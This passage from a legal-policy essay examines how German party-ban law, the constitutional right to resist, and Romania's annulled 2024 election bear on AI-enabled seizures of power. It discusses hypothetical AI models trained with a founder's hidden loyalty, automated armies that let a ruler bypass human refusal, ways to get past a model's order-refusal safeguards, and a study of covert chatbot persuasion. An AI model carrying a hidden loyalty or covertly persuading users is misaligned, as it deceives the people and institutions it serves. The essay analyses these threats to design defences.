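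### Who would apply over AI

Court control of party bans has done much of what the Basic Law's drafters wanted. No German chancellor has been able to close an opposition party by decree, and a government that wants a ban has to convince six judges in public. The weakness is that the applicants are politicians, who may wait until the target party is in office and will not apply against their own party.

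In the case of the AfD, the applicants are at least rivals who want the party to lose. The three test cases give less reason for confidence.

| Possible applicant | The president | The founder | The elected majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Takes orders from the president | Relies on the founder's models for advice | Belongs to the majority |
| Majority of parliament | Could apply, unless the president's party controls it | Could apply, but members have seen a minister's private messages published | Would be applying against itself |
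| Chamber of the states | Could apply while it is still able to meet | Could apply, if the states do not depend on the same models | Could apply, if the opposition governs enough states |

The states, acting through the Bundesrat, are the most promising of the three. They acted alone against the NPD in 2013, and they are taking steps now while the chancellor is reluctant. But many countries have no chamber that represents the states, and where one exists, an attacker can win votes in it, as the AfD has just done.

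A parliamentary minority could fill part of the gap. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can already ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a statute. If they could also ask it to review arrangements that risk AI-enabled entrenchment, the opposition could challenge the president's contract in the year the army signed it, when there would still be people to carry out the judges' order. The risk is that a minority could abuse this right. The AfD won 152 of the Bundestag's 630 seats in 2025, about six short of a quarter. With slightly more seats, it could have used this right to challenge every ministry's AI contract as a plot against the people.

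That risk seems tolerable if the consequences of an application are limited. A party ban destroys an organisation that people have voted for, which is a good reason to restrict who may ask for one. An order to remove one person's priority from an army's software would still leave a lawful commander with everything they need. The court could also keep the preliminary check it uses in party cases to throw out weak applications before they do harm.

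For the armed forces, another candidate is Germany's parliamentary commissioner, who can inspect any military unit without warning and demand files from the defence ministry. The commissioner cannot bring a case to the Federal Constitutional Court, but a legislature could add that power in cases about autonomous weapons, along with the right to test whose orders the weapons follow. The Bundestag elects the commissioner by majority vote, so the office would be of little use against an elected majority. It could still help against a president who had misled parliament about the contract.

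None of these applicants would know about the founder's secret loyalty unless somebody told them, most likely one of the few engineers who built it. The engineers need somebody to tell who can protect them and is able to apply. That person should be outside the ministries, because a minister's own advisers may run on the founder's models. The engineers don't need a right to go to court themselves, and granting one would invite complaints from disappointed employees across the industry.

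The two-thirds rule makes abuse harder, since a government that had won over five of the eight judges still could not ban its opponents. But it also lets three judges block action against an attacker, and after six years of appointments the elected majority could easily have three on its side. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the two-thirds rule for permanent measures, such as breaking up a company, and let a simple majority order temporary ones, such as suspending a software update or returning armed machines to human control.

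### Who could assess the evidence

The dispute over the AfD concerns public speeches, programmes and posts, yet a specialised agency, a team of eight experts and several courts have drawn different conclusions from them. Evidence about an AI model's loyalty would be much harder to interpret, and most of it would not be public. Training data and internal versions of a model sit on the company's own computers, so an outside group without a legal right of access could not study the founder's company as the Society studied the AfD.

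A state agency is the natural choice, but the AfD's experience suggests that it would be accused of acting on political orders. The party told the Cologne court that the 2025 classification was political and that the departing interior minister had ordered it. Whether or not this is true, the suspicion is hard to dispel because the domestic intelligence service answers to the interior ministry. The founder's lawyers would raise the same suspicion about a technical institute under the same minister. Such an institute would be worse than useless against the president, who could instruct it to find nothing.

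The judges could appoint their own experts, as courts do in disputes over medicine or engineering. But many AI experts work for the leading companies, used to work for them, or hope to. Two teams with different employers could therefore test the same model independently. If both found that it favoured its maker, the court would have good reason to believe them. If they disagreed, the court would at least know how uncertain the matter was, which might not be clear from a single report.

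The court would also have to check its own AI tools. In 2003 the judges stopped the proceedings because the state was present on both sides of the case. A similar conflict could arise if the court's staff used the founder's models to search the files and summarise the technical reports. The company under examination would then be helping to prepare the judgment, perhaps without anyone at the court noticing. For such a case the judges would need tools from another supplier, or much more time.

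They are least likely to have enough time. The AfD asked the Cologne court for an urgent order on 5 May 2025 and received it nearly ten months later. The main hearings will begin almost two years after the party sued. By then, a company that releases a new model every few months would have replaced the one in the complaint several times, and its lawyers could argue that the evidence concerned a product nobody used any more. A court could prevent this by ordering the company, on the first day, to hand over a complete copy of the model and its training records, which outside experts would keep until the case ended.

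## The right to resist as a last resort

If the courts act too late, or nobody enforces their rulings, the Basic Law leaves its defence to citizens. Article 20(4) gives all Germans "the right to resist any person seeking to abolish this constitutional order", but only "if no other remedy is available". Germans do not need approval from a minister or judge to exercise this right. But resistance succeeds only if enough people can make an attacker's plans fail, and AI could make the attacker less dependent on people's cooperation.

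### What Article 20(4) allows

Parliament added the right in June 1968 as a concession to critics of the emergency powers that the same reform gave the state. Nowrot (2016), in *Jenseits eines abwehrrechtlichen Ausnahmecharakters*, quotes the constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee, who called the right a liberal carrot to go with the authoritarian whip. The reform also let the government use the army against organised, armed insurgents who threaten the free democratic basic order. In zur debatte's *Messen mit zweierlei Maß* (2022), the law professor Andreas Fisahn distinguishes lawful resisters from insurgents by whether they aim to protect the constitution's essential principles or abolish them. In a real conflict, both sides may claim to be protecting those principles.

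The right applies against "any person", so it covers private attackers as well as officials. Nowrot says this is one of the few points lawyers agree on, although they still argue about attacks by foreign states. Most basic rights bind only the state, but citizens could invoke this one against the founder in the second test case without first showing that the company exercises public authority.

The order that citizens may defend consists of the principles in Article 20: democracy, the rule of law, the republic, the federal structure and the welfare state. Fisahn adds human dignity, because the eternity clause protects it too. This order is broader than the free democratic basic order, but the right applies only when an attacker is trying to get rid of the order, not when one of its principles is breached in a particular case. Two German states set a lower threshold. Hesse's constitution makes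 resistance to any unconstitutional use of public authority a right and a duty, and Bremen's does the same when public authorities violate the human rights in that constitution.

English translations use "seek" in both Article 20(4) and the article on party bans, but the German wording differs. The article on party bans uses a phrase that means being intent on something, while Article 20(4) uses a verb that means undertaking it. The criminal code uses the same verb for high treason and defines it to cover both an attempt and a completed crime. If the verb has that meaning in Article 20(4), citizens may resist before the attacker has won, but they may not resist mere preparations.

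The article does not list the acts it permits. Fisahn found no definition of resistance in the usual commentaries and borrowed one from the political scientist Bernd Ladwig, who includes any act, violent or peaceful, active or passive, by which people deliberately react to something they consider an unjustified political imposition. Under this definition, strikes, blockades and the use of force would all count. Nowrot thinks courts should interpret the right narrowly because it is an exception to the state's monopoly on force. Nobody has a duty to use the right, and it protects only people who are trying to preserve or restore the constitutional order.

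### No right to resist while the courts can help

*Widerstandsrecht*, a simple-language text from Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb), explains the last condition: citizens may resist when someone is destroying democracy and, for example, no court can prevent it.

The Federal Constitutional Court interpreted this condition strictly in its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union new powers. One complainant argued that Article 20(4) also gave people a right to go to court beforehand to stop the state from creating a situation in which Germans may resist. The judges found this part of the complaint inadmissible. They called the right to resist a "subsidiary exceptional right", which can apply only when legal remedies are so unlikely to succeed that resistance is the last way to maintain or restore the law. Someone asking a court to stop the abolition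 of the constitution therefore can't claim a violation of Article 20(4) in the same case.

This test can be met while the courts are still open. The president in the first test case has ignored a supreme court ruling that nobody can enforce, so no legal remedy is left. The elected majority is a harder case, because the courts still hear every complaint, but the judges who might object owe their posts to the party. A citizen could argue that such courts offer no real prospect of a remedy. Fisahn reports the usual view that resistance is unlawful once the courts have dismissed a complaint, and that citizens must accept the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment. On that view, a party that captures the court also removes the right to resist the party.

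In its 1956 judgment against the Communist Party, the court discussed an unwritten right to resist and also required that the injustice be obvious. That is easy to establish when tanks surround a parliament, but much harder when the only evidence is in a model's training data.

### Can a constitution regulate its own collapse?

Most German constitutional lawyers consider the article a mistake. They argue that it applies only once the constitutional order has stopped working, when political and military strength decide the outcome regardless of what the constitution permits. Isensee compared a legal right to resist to wooden iron, a contradiction in terms, and Schnapp wrote that the article is always inapplicable when someone applies it. The Basic Law allows constitutional complaints about the right to resist, but Schneider wrote that trying to imagine such a case made him dizzy. Critics also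 fear abuse by people who wrongly believe that the constitution is collapsing.

The objection is strong during a coup but weaker before and after it. If the coup fails, the courts will have to judge the people who blocked a road or disabled a military computer to stop it, and the article gives those people a defence. Knowing this in advance could encourage an official to refuse to cooperate with the coup. Nowrot also finds it rather old-fashioned to assume that law stops applying once the fighting starts, given how extensively international law now regulates war.

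His main reply is that the critics should start from normal times, not the emergency. The Basic Law treats the right to resist much like a basic right, so he applies the general theory of basic rights to it. One consequence is that the right already limits parliament. If parliament made it a crime to resist a future coup, citizens could challenge the law immediately.

Nowrot also makes the more ambitious claim that citizens can demand that the state act against private groups that threaten the constitution before resistance becomes necessary. German courts accept that basic rights can oblige the state to protect people from one another, for instance from threats to their lives. Nowrot derives a similar duty from the right to resist, but it is a duty to prevent the need for resistance rather than to promote it. The right exists only to protect the constitutional order, and successful resistance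 makes it unnecessary. Resistance also suspends the state's monopoly on force, and that monopoly helps to secure everyone else's freedom.

This would matter most for party bans. Only three bodies may apply for one, and nobody can now force them to. Under Nowrot's theory, any citizen could bring a constitutional complaint if these bodies failed to act, and similar claims would be possible over forfeiture and some association bans. He admits this comes close to letting anyone sue on the public's behalf, but replies that the court already allows something similar when voters challenge European treaties. He expects few complaints to succeed, because the three bodies have wide discretion and the court finds a breach of a duty to protect only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short.

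The court has shown little sympathy for such ideas. When the NPD tried to clear its name in 2013, the judges remarked that a request to force the three bodies to apply for a ban would be an inadmissible way around the rules. The earlier right that the complainant claimed in the Lisbon case resembles Nowrot's, although it concerned acts of the state and his concerns private threats. The judges did not rule out such a right, but held only that the complainant had not shown convincingly enough that it could matter in that case.

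Nowrot's version would be more useful against the founder than resistance itself. While the courts still worked, a citizen could demand that the government test the AI models in its ministries and army for hidden loyalties. A government that had never tested any would have done nothing, which is the clearest breach of a duty to protect. The theory is less helpful against the president's contract, because that threat comes from the state. To challenge the contract, a citizen would need something like the right claimed in the Lisbon case.

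### The right to resist in other constitutions

Many other countries have such a right. *When to Overthrow your Government* (Ginsburg, Lansberg-Rodriguez and Versteeg, 2013) examines every national constitution written from 1781 to 2011. It counts any provision that lets people act against the government in certain circumstances, from disobeying an unlawful order to armed insurrection. For more than a century, only about 5 per cent of constitutions had one. The share rose to about 10 per cent in the 1980s and about 20 per cent by 2011, and may have changed since.

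One study found statistical support for two explanations of why countries adopt a constitutional right to resist. New democracies might adopt it as insurance against a return to dictatorship, while coup leaders might adopt it to justify how they took power. Jerry Rawlings, who overthrew Ghana's military government in 1979, added a right to resist to the new constitution. Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, oversaw the drafting of a constitution with a similar right after he won the presidency.

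| Circumstance | Increase in the chance of adopting the right in a given year |
|---|---|
| Democratic transition in the past four years | 1.54 percentage points |
| Coup in the past five years | 0.86 percentage points |
| Each coup in the country's history | 0.13 percentage points |
| Full democracy rather than full autocracy | 0.12 percentage points |

Recent coups had a measurable effect only in Latin America, where they raised the yearly chance of a country adopting a right to resist by 2.2 percentage points. Neither economic development nor adoption by neighbouring countries made a measurable difference worldwide. These are correlations, so they don't prove why any particular country adopted the right, but they are a good reason not to treat it as evidence that a government accepts limits on its power.

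Ginsburg and colleagues left to later research whether the right works in practice, but they described some revealing cases. During Ghana's election in 2000, soldiers began destroying ballot boxes at a polling station in Accra. In a radio interview, the president of the bar association read out the constitution's article on resisting interference with voting. The radio station kept repeating the interview, and a couple of hours later voters chased the soldiers away. In Honduras in 2009, by contrast, the ousted president and the new government both relied on the same article of the constitution. He called for an insurrection to restore him to office, while his opponents said that his removal had itself been an insurrection under that article.

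### Why rulers have needed cooperation

The radio broadcast in Accra made it easier for people to act together. Ginsburg and colleagues use a model by the political scientist Barry Weingast to explain why this matters. In the model, a ruler faces two citizens and has either one arrested for protesting alone, but falls if both protest. Neither wants to protest alone, so they need a shared understanding of when the ruler has gone too far. A constitutional right or a court ruling can provide it.

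The model is based on the assumption that a ruler can't survive if everyone resists at once. This has been reasonable because rulers need people to carry weapons, collect taxes and run the railways. Germany's best-known example is the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, which Fisahn cites as a case of successful resistance. Rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a new chancellor, and army commanders refused to fight them. But workers began a general strike, and many senior civil servants refused to take the new government's orders. The putschists could not govern and gave up within days.

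AI could make that assumption false. If machines replaced the soldiers, as in Forethought's scenarios, the ruler would not have to worry about mutiny. Automated administration would matter almost as much. Such software could have paid the rebels in 1920, drafted their decrees and kept some of the trains running during the strike. A ruler with both might stay in power even if everyone agreed that the ruler had broken the constitution and united in opposition.

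People would also find it harder to reach that agreement. The ruler's systems could identify organisers before a protest, or flood their messaging groups with false times and meeting places. A radio station that depended on the ruler's AI to check its broadcasts might never have aired the interview in Accra. Article 20(4) may permit force in an extreme case, but citizens with rifles would have little chance against an automated army that does not desert.

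All this assumes almost complete automation. A partly automated state still needs technicians, power station workers and foreign suppliers of chips and spare parts. Some of these people would have much more leverage than an individual soldier has, because a few dozen specialists might be able to stop the whole force. But a ruler can bribe or guard a few dozen specialists more easily than a whole army.

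### A moment that is easy to miss

The right to resist is meant to begin late, and the president's case shows how dangerous that could be. For three years the courts can still examine the contract, so nobody has a right to resist it. Some lawyers would say the right begins when the machines close parliament, because the attempt to abolish the constitutional order is then clear. A stricter reading would make citizens wait until the supreme court has ruled and the president has ignored the ruling. By then the machines control the capital. The strikers of 1920 also acted after the troops had arrived, but they could still win because the putschists needed workers and officials every day.

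The founder's case may never reach such a moment. Ministers and voters don't know that the models have a hidden loyalty, so the injustice is not obvious to them. The engineers who built it know, but they have another remedy as long as they can go to an independent authority or a court. Article 20(4) would probably not protect an engineer who sabotaged the company's computers instead.

When an elected majority entrenches itself, people can see what is happening, but no single day marks the change. Fisahn argues that resisting a gradual slide into authoritarian rule is, at first sight, not lawful under Article 20(4). He cites Donald Trump's presidency and Viktor Orbán's election in Hungary as evidence that elected leaders can rebuild a political system by democratic means while the courts fail to stop them or even help them.

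Hesse's lower threshold would let people act sooner. But they would be resisting particular laws that many of their neighbours considered legitimate, and every group with a grievance could claim the same right, so an early right to use force would be too dangerous. Milder acts of resistance are easier to defend because they do less damage when the person resisting is mistaken.

### Refusal by soldiers, officials and engineers

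Ginsburg and colleagues distinguish between constitutions that let people disobey and those that let them revolt. Rwanda's 2003 constitution lets citizens disobey a superior's order if it seriously and manifestly violates human rights. The Maldives forbids its security forces to obey manifestly illegal orders. Huber counts the duty of loyalty of German officials, soldiers and judges among the instruments of militant democracy, and their duties can include refusing such an order.

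The best time to refuse an automated army is while people still hold the jobs it would take over. Officers have to test the machines, accept delivery and hand over guard posts, and they could refuse at any of these steps if the contract requires the machines to obey the president's orders even when those orders are illegal.

The main objection is that armed forces may start to decide who governs. In the Maldives in 2012, police officers invoked the constitution and called on Mohamed Nasheed, the country's first democratically elected president, to resign, which he did. Nasheed had been defying court orders and having opponents arrested, and his own allies had argued for the constitutional provisions on illegal orders. Even so, a police force that can remove one president threatens the next. The law should therefore protect people who refuse a particular order, with quick court review, but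 not those who demand a resignation. A president can also transfer those who refuse until someone agrees to accept the machines, so the rule would work better if delivery required approval from several people whom the president could not dismiss.

Engineers at private companies have no comparable constitutional duty. A law could protect them from dismissal if they refused to build a hidden loyalty into a model or to remove its safeguards for one customer. Limiting the law to a narrow list of acts would mostly answer companies' objection that any employee who disliked a military contract could block it, since few legitimate contracts require a company to deceive its customer. A more serious weakness is that a founder who wanted such changes would need only a few willing engineers, and fewer still if AI did their work. Refusals would still help, because the founder would have to approach more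 people and risk that one of them would reveal the request.

### Protected disclosure

Telling an authority about an AI system's secret loyalty is much less drastic than resistance, and it can work while the courts still function. But existing whistleblower protections may not cover it. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Since the act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out entrenchment, an engineer who reported a secret loyalty might have to rely on other laws.

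Companies and governments reasonably worry that a report may be false or malicious, and that the evidence disclosed may include trade secrets or details of weapons that an enemy could use. These worries justify sending reports to a small, independent body with security clearance and penalising people who knowingly lie, but they don't justify making employees report to their own managers first, because the managers may have ordered the loyalty.

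Protection from dismissal might not be enough for an engineer who has seen the founder publish a minister's private messages. The company's models may also monitor its staff, so the founder could learn of a report before the authority reads it. An engineer would need a way to report outside the company's systems, and probably some financial support, since a court could take years to award compensation.

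### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If machines replace the people who might have refused, designers could build refusal into the machines. Anthropic, for instance, has written tests of legitimate power for its own models. Article 20(4) gives software no rights, so refusal would be a safety requirement for the equipment. Disobedience is a better model for these machines than revolt. A machine that receives an order to close parliament should refuse, record the order and alert several authorities. It should not arrest the president, because a machine that could do that would be a new danger to the constitution.

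One objection is that lawfulness is often a matter of judgement on which soldiers and judges disagree, and a wrong refusal during an invasion could lead to many deaths. The requirement could be limited to manifestly illegal orders, such as orders to use force against a parliament or a court, or orders from someone whose term of office has ended. Even these cases can be difficult if the election result is in dispute or if someone forges a court order. The machines would need a reliable way to check who holds office, and whoever controlled that check would have considerable power.

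A company that decides which orders an army's machines will reject also gains some control over the army, and it could pass off a hidden loyalty as a safeguard. The state should therefore set the rules by statute and have independent teams test them. But the government could then weaken the rules, and the president might order machines that refuse nothing. To prevent this, changes to the safeguards could require approval from parliament and a court as well as the defence ministry.

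Soldiers differ in their consciences, information and courage, so a commander can't be sure how many will obey. That uncertainty is an advantage of human refusal that is hard to reproduce with AI. A thousand copies of one model are likely to respond to an order in much the same way. If the president finds wording that gets past one copy's safeguard, it may work on all of them. Using models from several suppliers, with different training, would restore some of the uncertainty but make the force more expensive and harder to coordinate.

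Such safeguards would help most against the president, whose plan depends on an obviously illegal order. The founder would leave them out or train the models to ignore them. They would hardly hinder the elected majority, because its software receives only requests that look lawful, such as drawing a constituency boundary or selecting a tax return for inspection.

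## Romania's annulled election and digital interference

On 6 December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election because of how one candidate had campaigned online. The annulment is the closest precedent for using militant democracy against technology. The judges acted on their own initiative, two days after the intelligence they relied on became public, and made no finding about what the candidate would do in office. A German party ban, by contrast, requires an applicant, a trial and proof of the party's aims.

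### What the court decided

Călin Georgescu, an anti-Western nationalist without a party, came first in the first round on 24 November, though he had been almost unknown a few weeks earlier. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) records that he unexpectedly won 22.94 per cent of the vote, more than two million votes. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, in a runoff on 8 December. Two other candidates asked for an annulment, alleging breaches of campaign finance rules. Romania's Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes that the interior ministry and the intelligence services had prepared for the national defence council.

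*Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, lists the main allegations: 25,000 paid TikTok accounts, more than 100 influencers, spending of over €1 million, and 85,000 failed cyberattacks. Romania's defence council had also complained that TikTok favoured one candidate by not labelling his videos as election material.

All nine judges of the Constitutional Court of Romania supported the ruling, *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024). They found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that evaded electoral law and abused social media algorithms. Much of the material lacked the marks that Romanian law requires on election advertising, so voters could not recognise it as advertising. The judges also found that the candidates had not competed on equal terms, because one candidate's greater visibility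 online reduced that of the others. The promoted candidate had declared a campaign budget of zero lei, which the judges thought impossible for a campaign of that size and which the intelligence notes contradicted.

The ruling names neither Georgescu nor Russia. It mentions artificial intelligence several times and holds that candidates, parties and their supporters must use it transparently, since voters may otherwise be misled or unable to form an opinion. But it identifies no AI system and does not explain how AI was used in this campaign. The zero-lei budget is the only figure in the findings. The judges did not estimate how many people saw the videos or changed their votes.

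The judges based their authority to annul the election on Article 146(f) of the constitution, under which the court ensures that presidential elections follow the proper procedure and confirms the results. They refused to read this article narrowly, because the court's general task is to guarantee the supremacy of the constitution. Romania's election law has detailed rules on annulment, which candidates can invoke, but the judges did not mention them in the ruling.

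The judges cancelled the whole process, including the nominations, and told the government to set a new date. Voting abroad had already begun, and up to 37,000 people had cast ballots, according to OSW (2024), a Warsaw research centre. President Iohannis was to stay in office until a new president took the oath.

### The exclusion of Georgescu and the rerun

Georgescu registered again for the new election, but the central electoral bureau rejected his candidacy on 9 March 2025, reasoning that it could not accept the person whose conduct had led to the annulment. The Constitutional Court upheld the rejection two days later, though no criminal court had convicted him.

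In the May rerun, George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, won the first round with about 41 per cent, but Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff with just under 54 per cent. Lasconi and her supporters had suggested that the annulment was partly meant to help the Social Democrats, the largest party in parliament, whose candidate had missed the 2024 runoff by fewer than 3,000 votes. If so, it failed, since the governing parties' joint candidate came third in the rerun.

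Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, where three judges unanimously declared it inadmissible. The right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights covers only the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president can delay laws but not make them. The right to a fair hearing covers civil rights and criminal charges, but standing for president is a political right. Georgescu gave no arguments for his complaints about free expression and association. The court's *Q&A* (2025) states that the court judged neither the fairness of the election nor the decision to annul it, although some commentators treated the outcome as approval of the annulment.

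The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, also declined to judge the Romanian ruling but came closer to a review. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out standards that any such ruling should meet.

| Standard | The Romanian ruling |
|---|---|
| A clear legal basis if a court acts without an application | A general power to oversee presidential elections |
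| A chance for affected candidates to submit views and evidence | The ruling records no hearing of the candidates |
| Genuine and objective doubts about the result, though not proof that it changed | An assertion that the campaign distorted the vote, without an estimate |
| Precise violations and evidence, and no sole reliance on classified intelligence | Summaries from intelligence notes declassified two days earlier |

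By these standards the ruling looks weak on all four points. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, reaches a similar conclusion about the procedure. The ruling is easier to defend on substance, because the Venice Commission itself accepts that gross violations of campaign rules can justify an annulment even though nobody can count the votes they changed. If judges could not act on such violations, the rules would have little effect.

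The Commission doubts that a candidate's messages alone could justify an annulment, because free speech is protected. Breaking the rules on campaign funding and transparency can justify one if the breach may have influenced the outcome. But success on social media is not itself a breach, and judges must be careful before attributing other people's posts to a candidate. The Commission also notes that most member states let a candidate whose violations caused an annulment stand again.

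### A threshold, a decision-maker and evidence

In *Digital Militant Democracy* (2026), the Polish legal scholar Michalina Marcia uses the title phrase for democracies' attempts to defend elections against digital manipulation. She thinks that constitutional law has to respond to such manipulation and that a free choice requires more than an accurate vote count, but she objects to leaving judges to improvise the response after the vote.

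Nobody has settled how much interference justifies annulling an election. A court might look at the number of voters reached, the volume of false material or the timing, and each could give a different answer. It would also have to decide whether the rules cover private messaging groups and informal networks of supporters. Germany's potentiality requirement is vague too, but it gives judges a test to apply. The Romanian ruling contains no test, so a future court could use it against almost any candidate who did unexpectedly well online.

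It is equally unclear who should decide. A constitutional court may be unable to tell an organised operation from ordinary enthusiasm, or a foreign campaign from domestic cheating. Marcia adds that parties could exploit the uncertainty, for instance by spreading a deepfake of their own candidate to get an election annulled. She recommends that legislatures define unlawful digital interference in advance, name the bodies that may complain and the one that decides, and require courts and electoral authorities to work with cybersecurity agencies. These rules would also let authorities correct interference quickly during the campaign, which does much less damage than cancelling the vote.

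Her own account shows how uncertain the evidence remains. She writes that the court annulled the election because of massive Russian hybrid attacks, but President Dan disagrees. *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (Nitu, 2026) reports that he said in November 2026 that the annulment rested on opaque funding and promotion and the abuse of social networks, not on Russian influence. The text of the ruling supports Dan. The court had notes from the foreign intelligence service and wrote that no state or non-state body should run disinformation campaigns in an election, but it attributed nothing to a particular country.

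The ruling still has defenders, including Dan, who became president through the rerun. As *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026) reports, the presidency concedes that the evidence was incomplete when the court ruled, because there was no time to verify it, but maintains that later checks confirmed it. The presidency also argues that judges need not measure the effect of a media campaign, and that the distortion was obvious because a candidate polling at 3 per cent two weeks before the vote won 23 per cent.

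His sudden rise is weaker evidence than it seems. The polls may have missed his supporters, or he may have won them over lawfully, and the rise does not show which votes came from undeclared advertising. The zero-lei budget is better evidence because it concerns a rule that applied to every candidate, and accountants can check whether he followed it. The timing also supports the court's decision. Two days later, Romania might have elected him president, with command of the armed forces, and removing him then would have been much harder. Cancelling the vote early and holding another was milder in this respect.

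Opinion in Romania remains divided over the annulment. The court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, who was one of the nine judges, says the ruling alerted the world to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*). Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the same court, calls the annulment a black mark on its history (Novacovici and Hera, 2026, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*). A partisan report by AUR (2025) describes it as a coup. Lasconi had the most to gain from her opponent's removal, yet she condemned the ruling the day it was issued (Cristescu, 2026, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor*).

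### How persuasive AI is

The case for intervening depends on whether digital campaigns can change enough votes to affect the result. Two large experiments from 2026 tested AI persuasion directly, though with chatbots rather than video feeds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the trained or selected groups. The debaters among them had each reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

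| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and length. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell when claims were false.

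The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased donations by an average of 21.3 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. An attacker would therefore have to reach people shortly before an election or keep talking to them. The participants had also agreed to be in a study, and most voters do not spend 14 minutes debating policy with an AI.

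Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot that people use for their own purposes can change their political views. They built an assistant, which 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

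The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. For support of a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects corresponded to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers chose a topic that touches on jobs and money, paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and added features that steered users towards economics. Even so, 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered the subject. Those who did were barely persuaded, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to find the assistant biased, and less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to push harder, which would make it easier to catch.

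The experiment's limits matter for the second test case. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas the founder's engineers could train the model to persuade. The founder also has less need to influence the public. A few officials who ask an AI adviser for recommendations on the break-up bill every day give it all the opportunities to persuade that the chatbot lacked. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a dispute depend on the best AI, its supplier can also tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the AI will argue for.

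Neither experiment can show whether the Romanian ruling was right about the votes. An effect of 1 percentage point would not lift a candidate from 3 per cent to 23. But Georgescu's campaign hid only who was paying for it, not its message, and it gave an obscure candidate a mass audience, which neither study tried to do. A small effect can also decide a crowded first round, and in this one fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third. The studies are still evidence against assuming that any covert use of AI makes an election unfree. A court should ask for evidence of how many people a campaign reached, and how often, before it infers that voters lost their freedom to choose.

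### Regulating data and behaviour instead of content

If the effect on votes is so hard to prove, it makes sense to regulate the means of manipulation before the vote. *From Content to Structure in Democratic Self-Defense*, a June 2026 paper by You-Hao Lai, proposes this. Lai is a legal scholar from Taiwan, which faces some of the heaviest foreign information manipulation in the world. Lai thinks militant democracy theory has neglected foreign states and focused too much on deciding which content is false or harmful. Removing posts one at a time never catches up with an operation that can produce thousands more, and responding with more speech only adds to the volume.

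Lai would instead use privacy law to limit the personal data, including data sent abroad, that campaigns use to target people. AI systems would have to meet safety standards and include safeguards against misuse. Platforms would have to detect groups of accounts that pretend to be independent, and trace covert foreign money behind them. Companies controlled by authoritarian governments would face stricter duties as a condition of selling their services.

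This approach fits most of the Romanian case. Undeclared funding and paid accounts posing as ordinary fans are wrong whatever the videos contain, so a regulator can act without ruling on a candidate's opinions. Someone must still judge whether a thousand similar posts are a coordinated operation or a popular joke, which is the difficulty Marcia raised about courts. But a mistake at this stage reduces some accounts' reach for a few days rather than cancelling a whole country's votes.

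Lai argues for a larger state role against foreign regimes, which domestic courts cannot reach, and assumes that ordinary law can deal with those responsible for threats at home. But the founder is a domestic threat whom ordinary law mostly misses. Lai's second measure would therefore matter most here, provided that the safety standards covered hidden loyalties as well as disinformation.

In November 2025 the European Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a policy programme against foreign manipulation and disinformation. It includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which member states can choose to join, a network of fact-checkers, guidance on the use of AI in elections, and a protocol for responding to serious incidents on large platforms. Most of this is coordination and advice, and the binding duties come from other laws, mainly the Digital Services Act, which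 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under that act eleven days after the Romanian ruling. The Shield could help a national authority notice a campaign like Georgescu's in time, but it does not specify when a court may annul a vote.

### Annulment and entrenchment

The Romanian case resembles the situations militant democracy was designed for, because Georgescu was a challenger who held no office, commanded no forces and could not have stopped the ruling. It is at most a precedent for preventing someone from gaining power by digital means, and it offers little guidance on removing someone who already has power.

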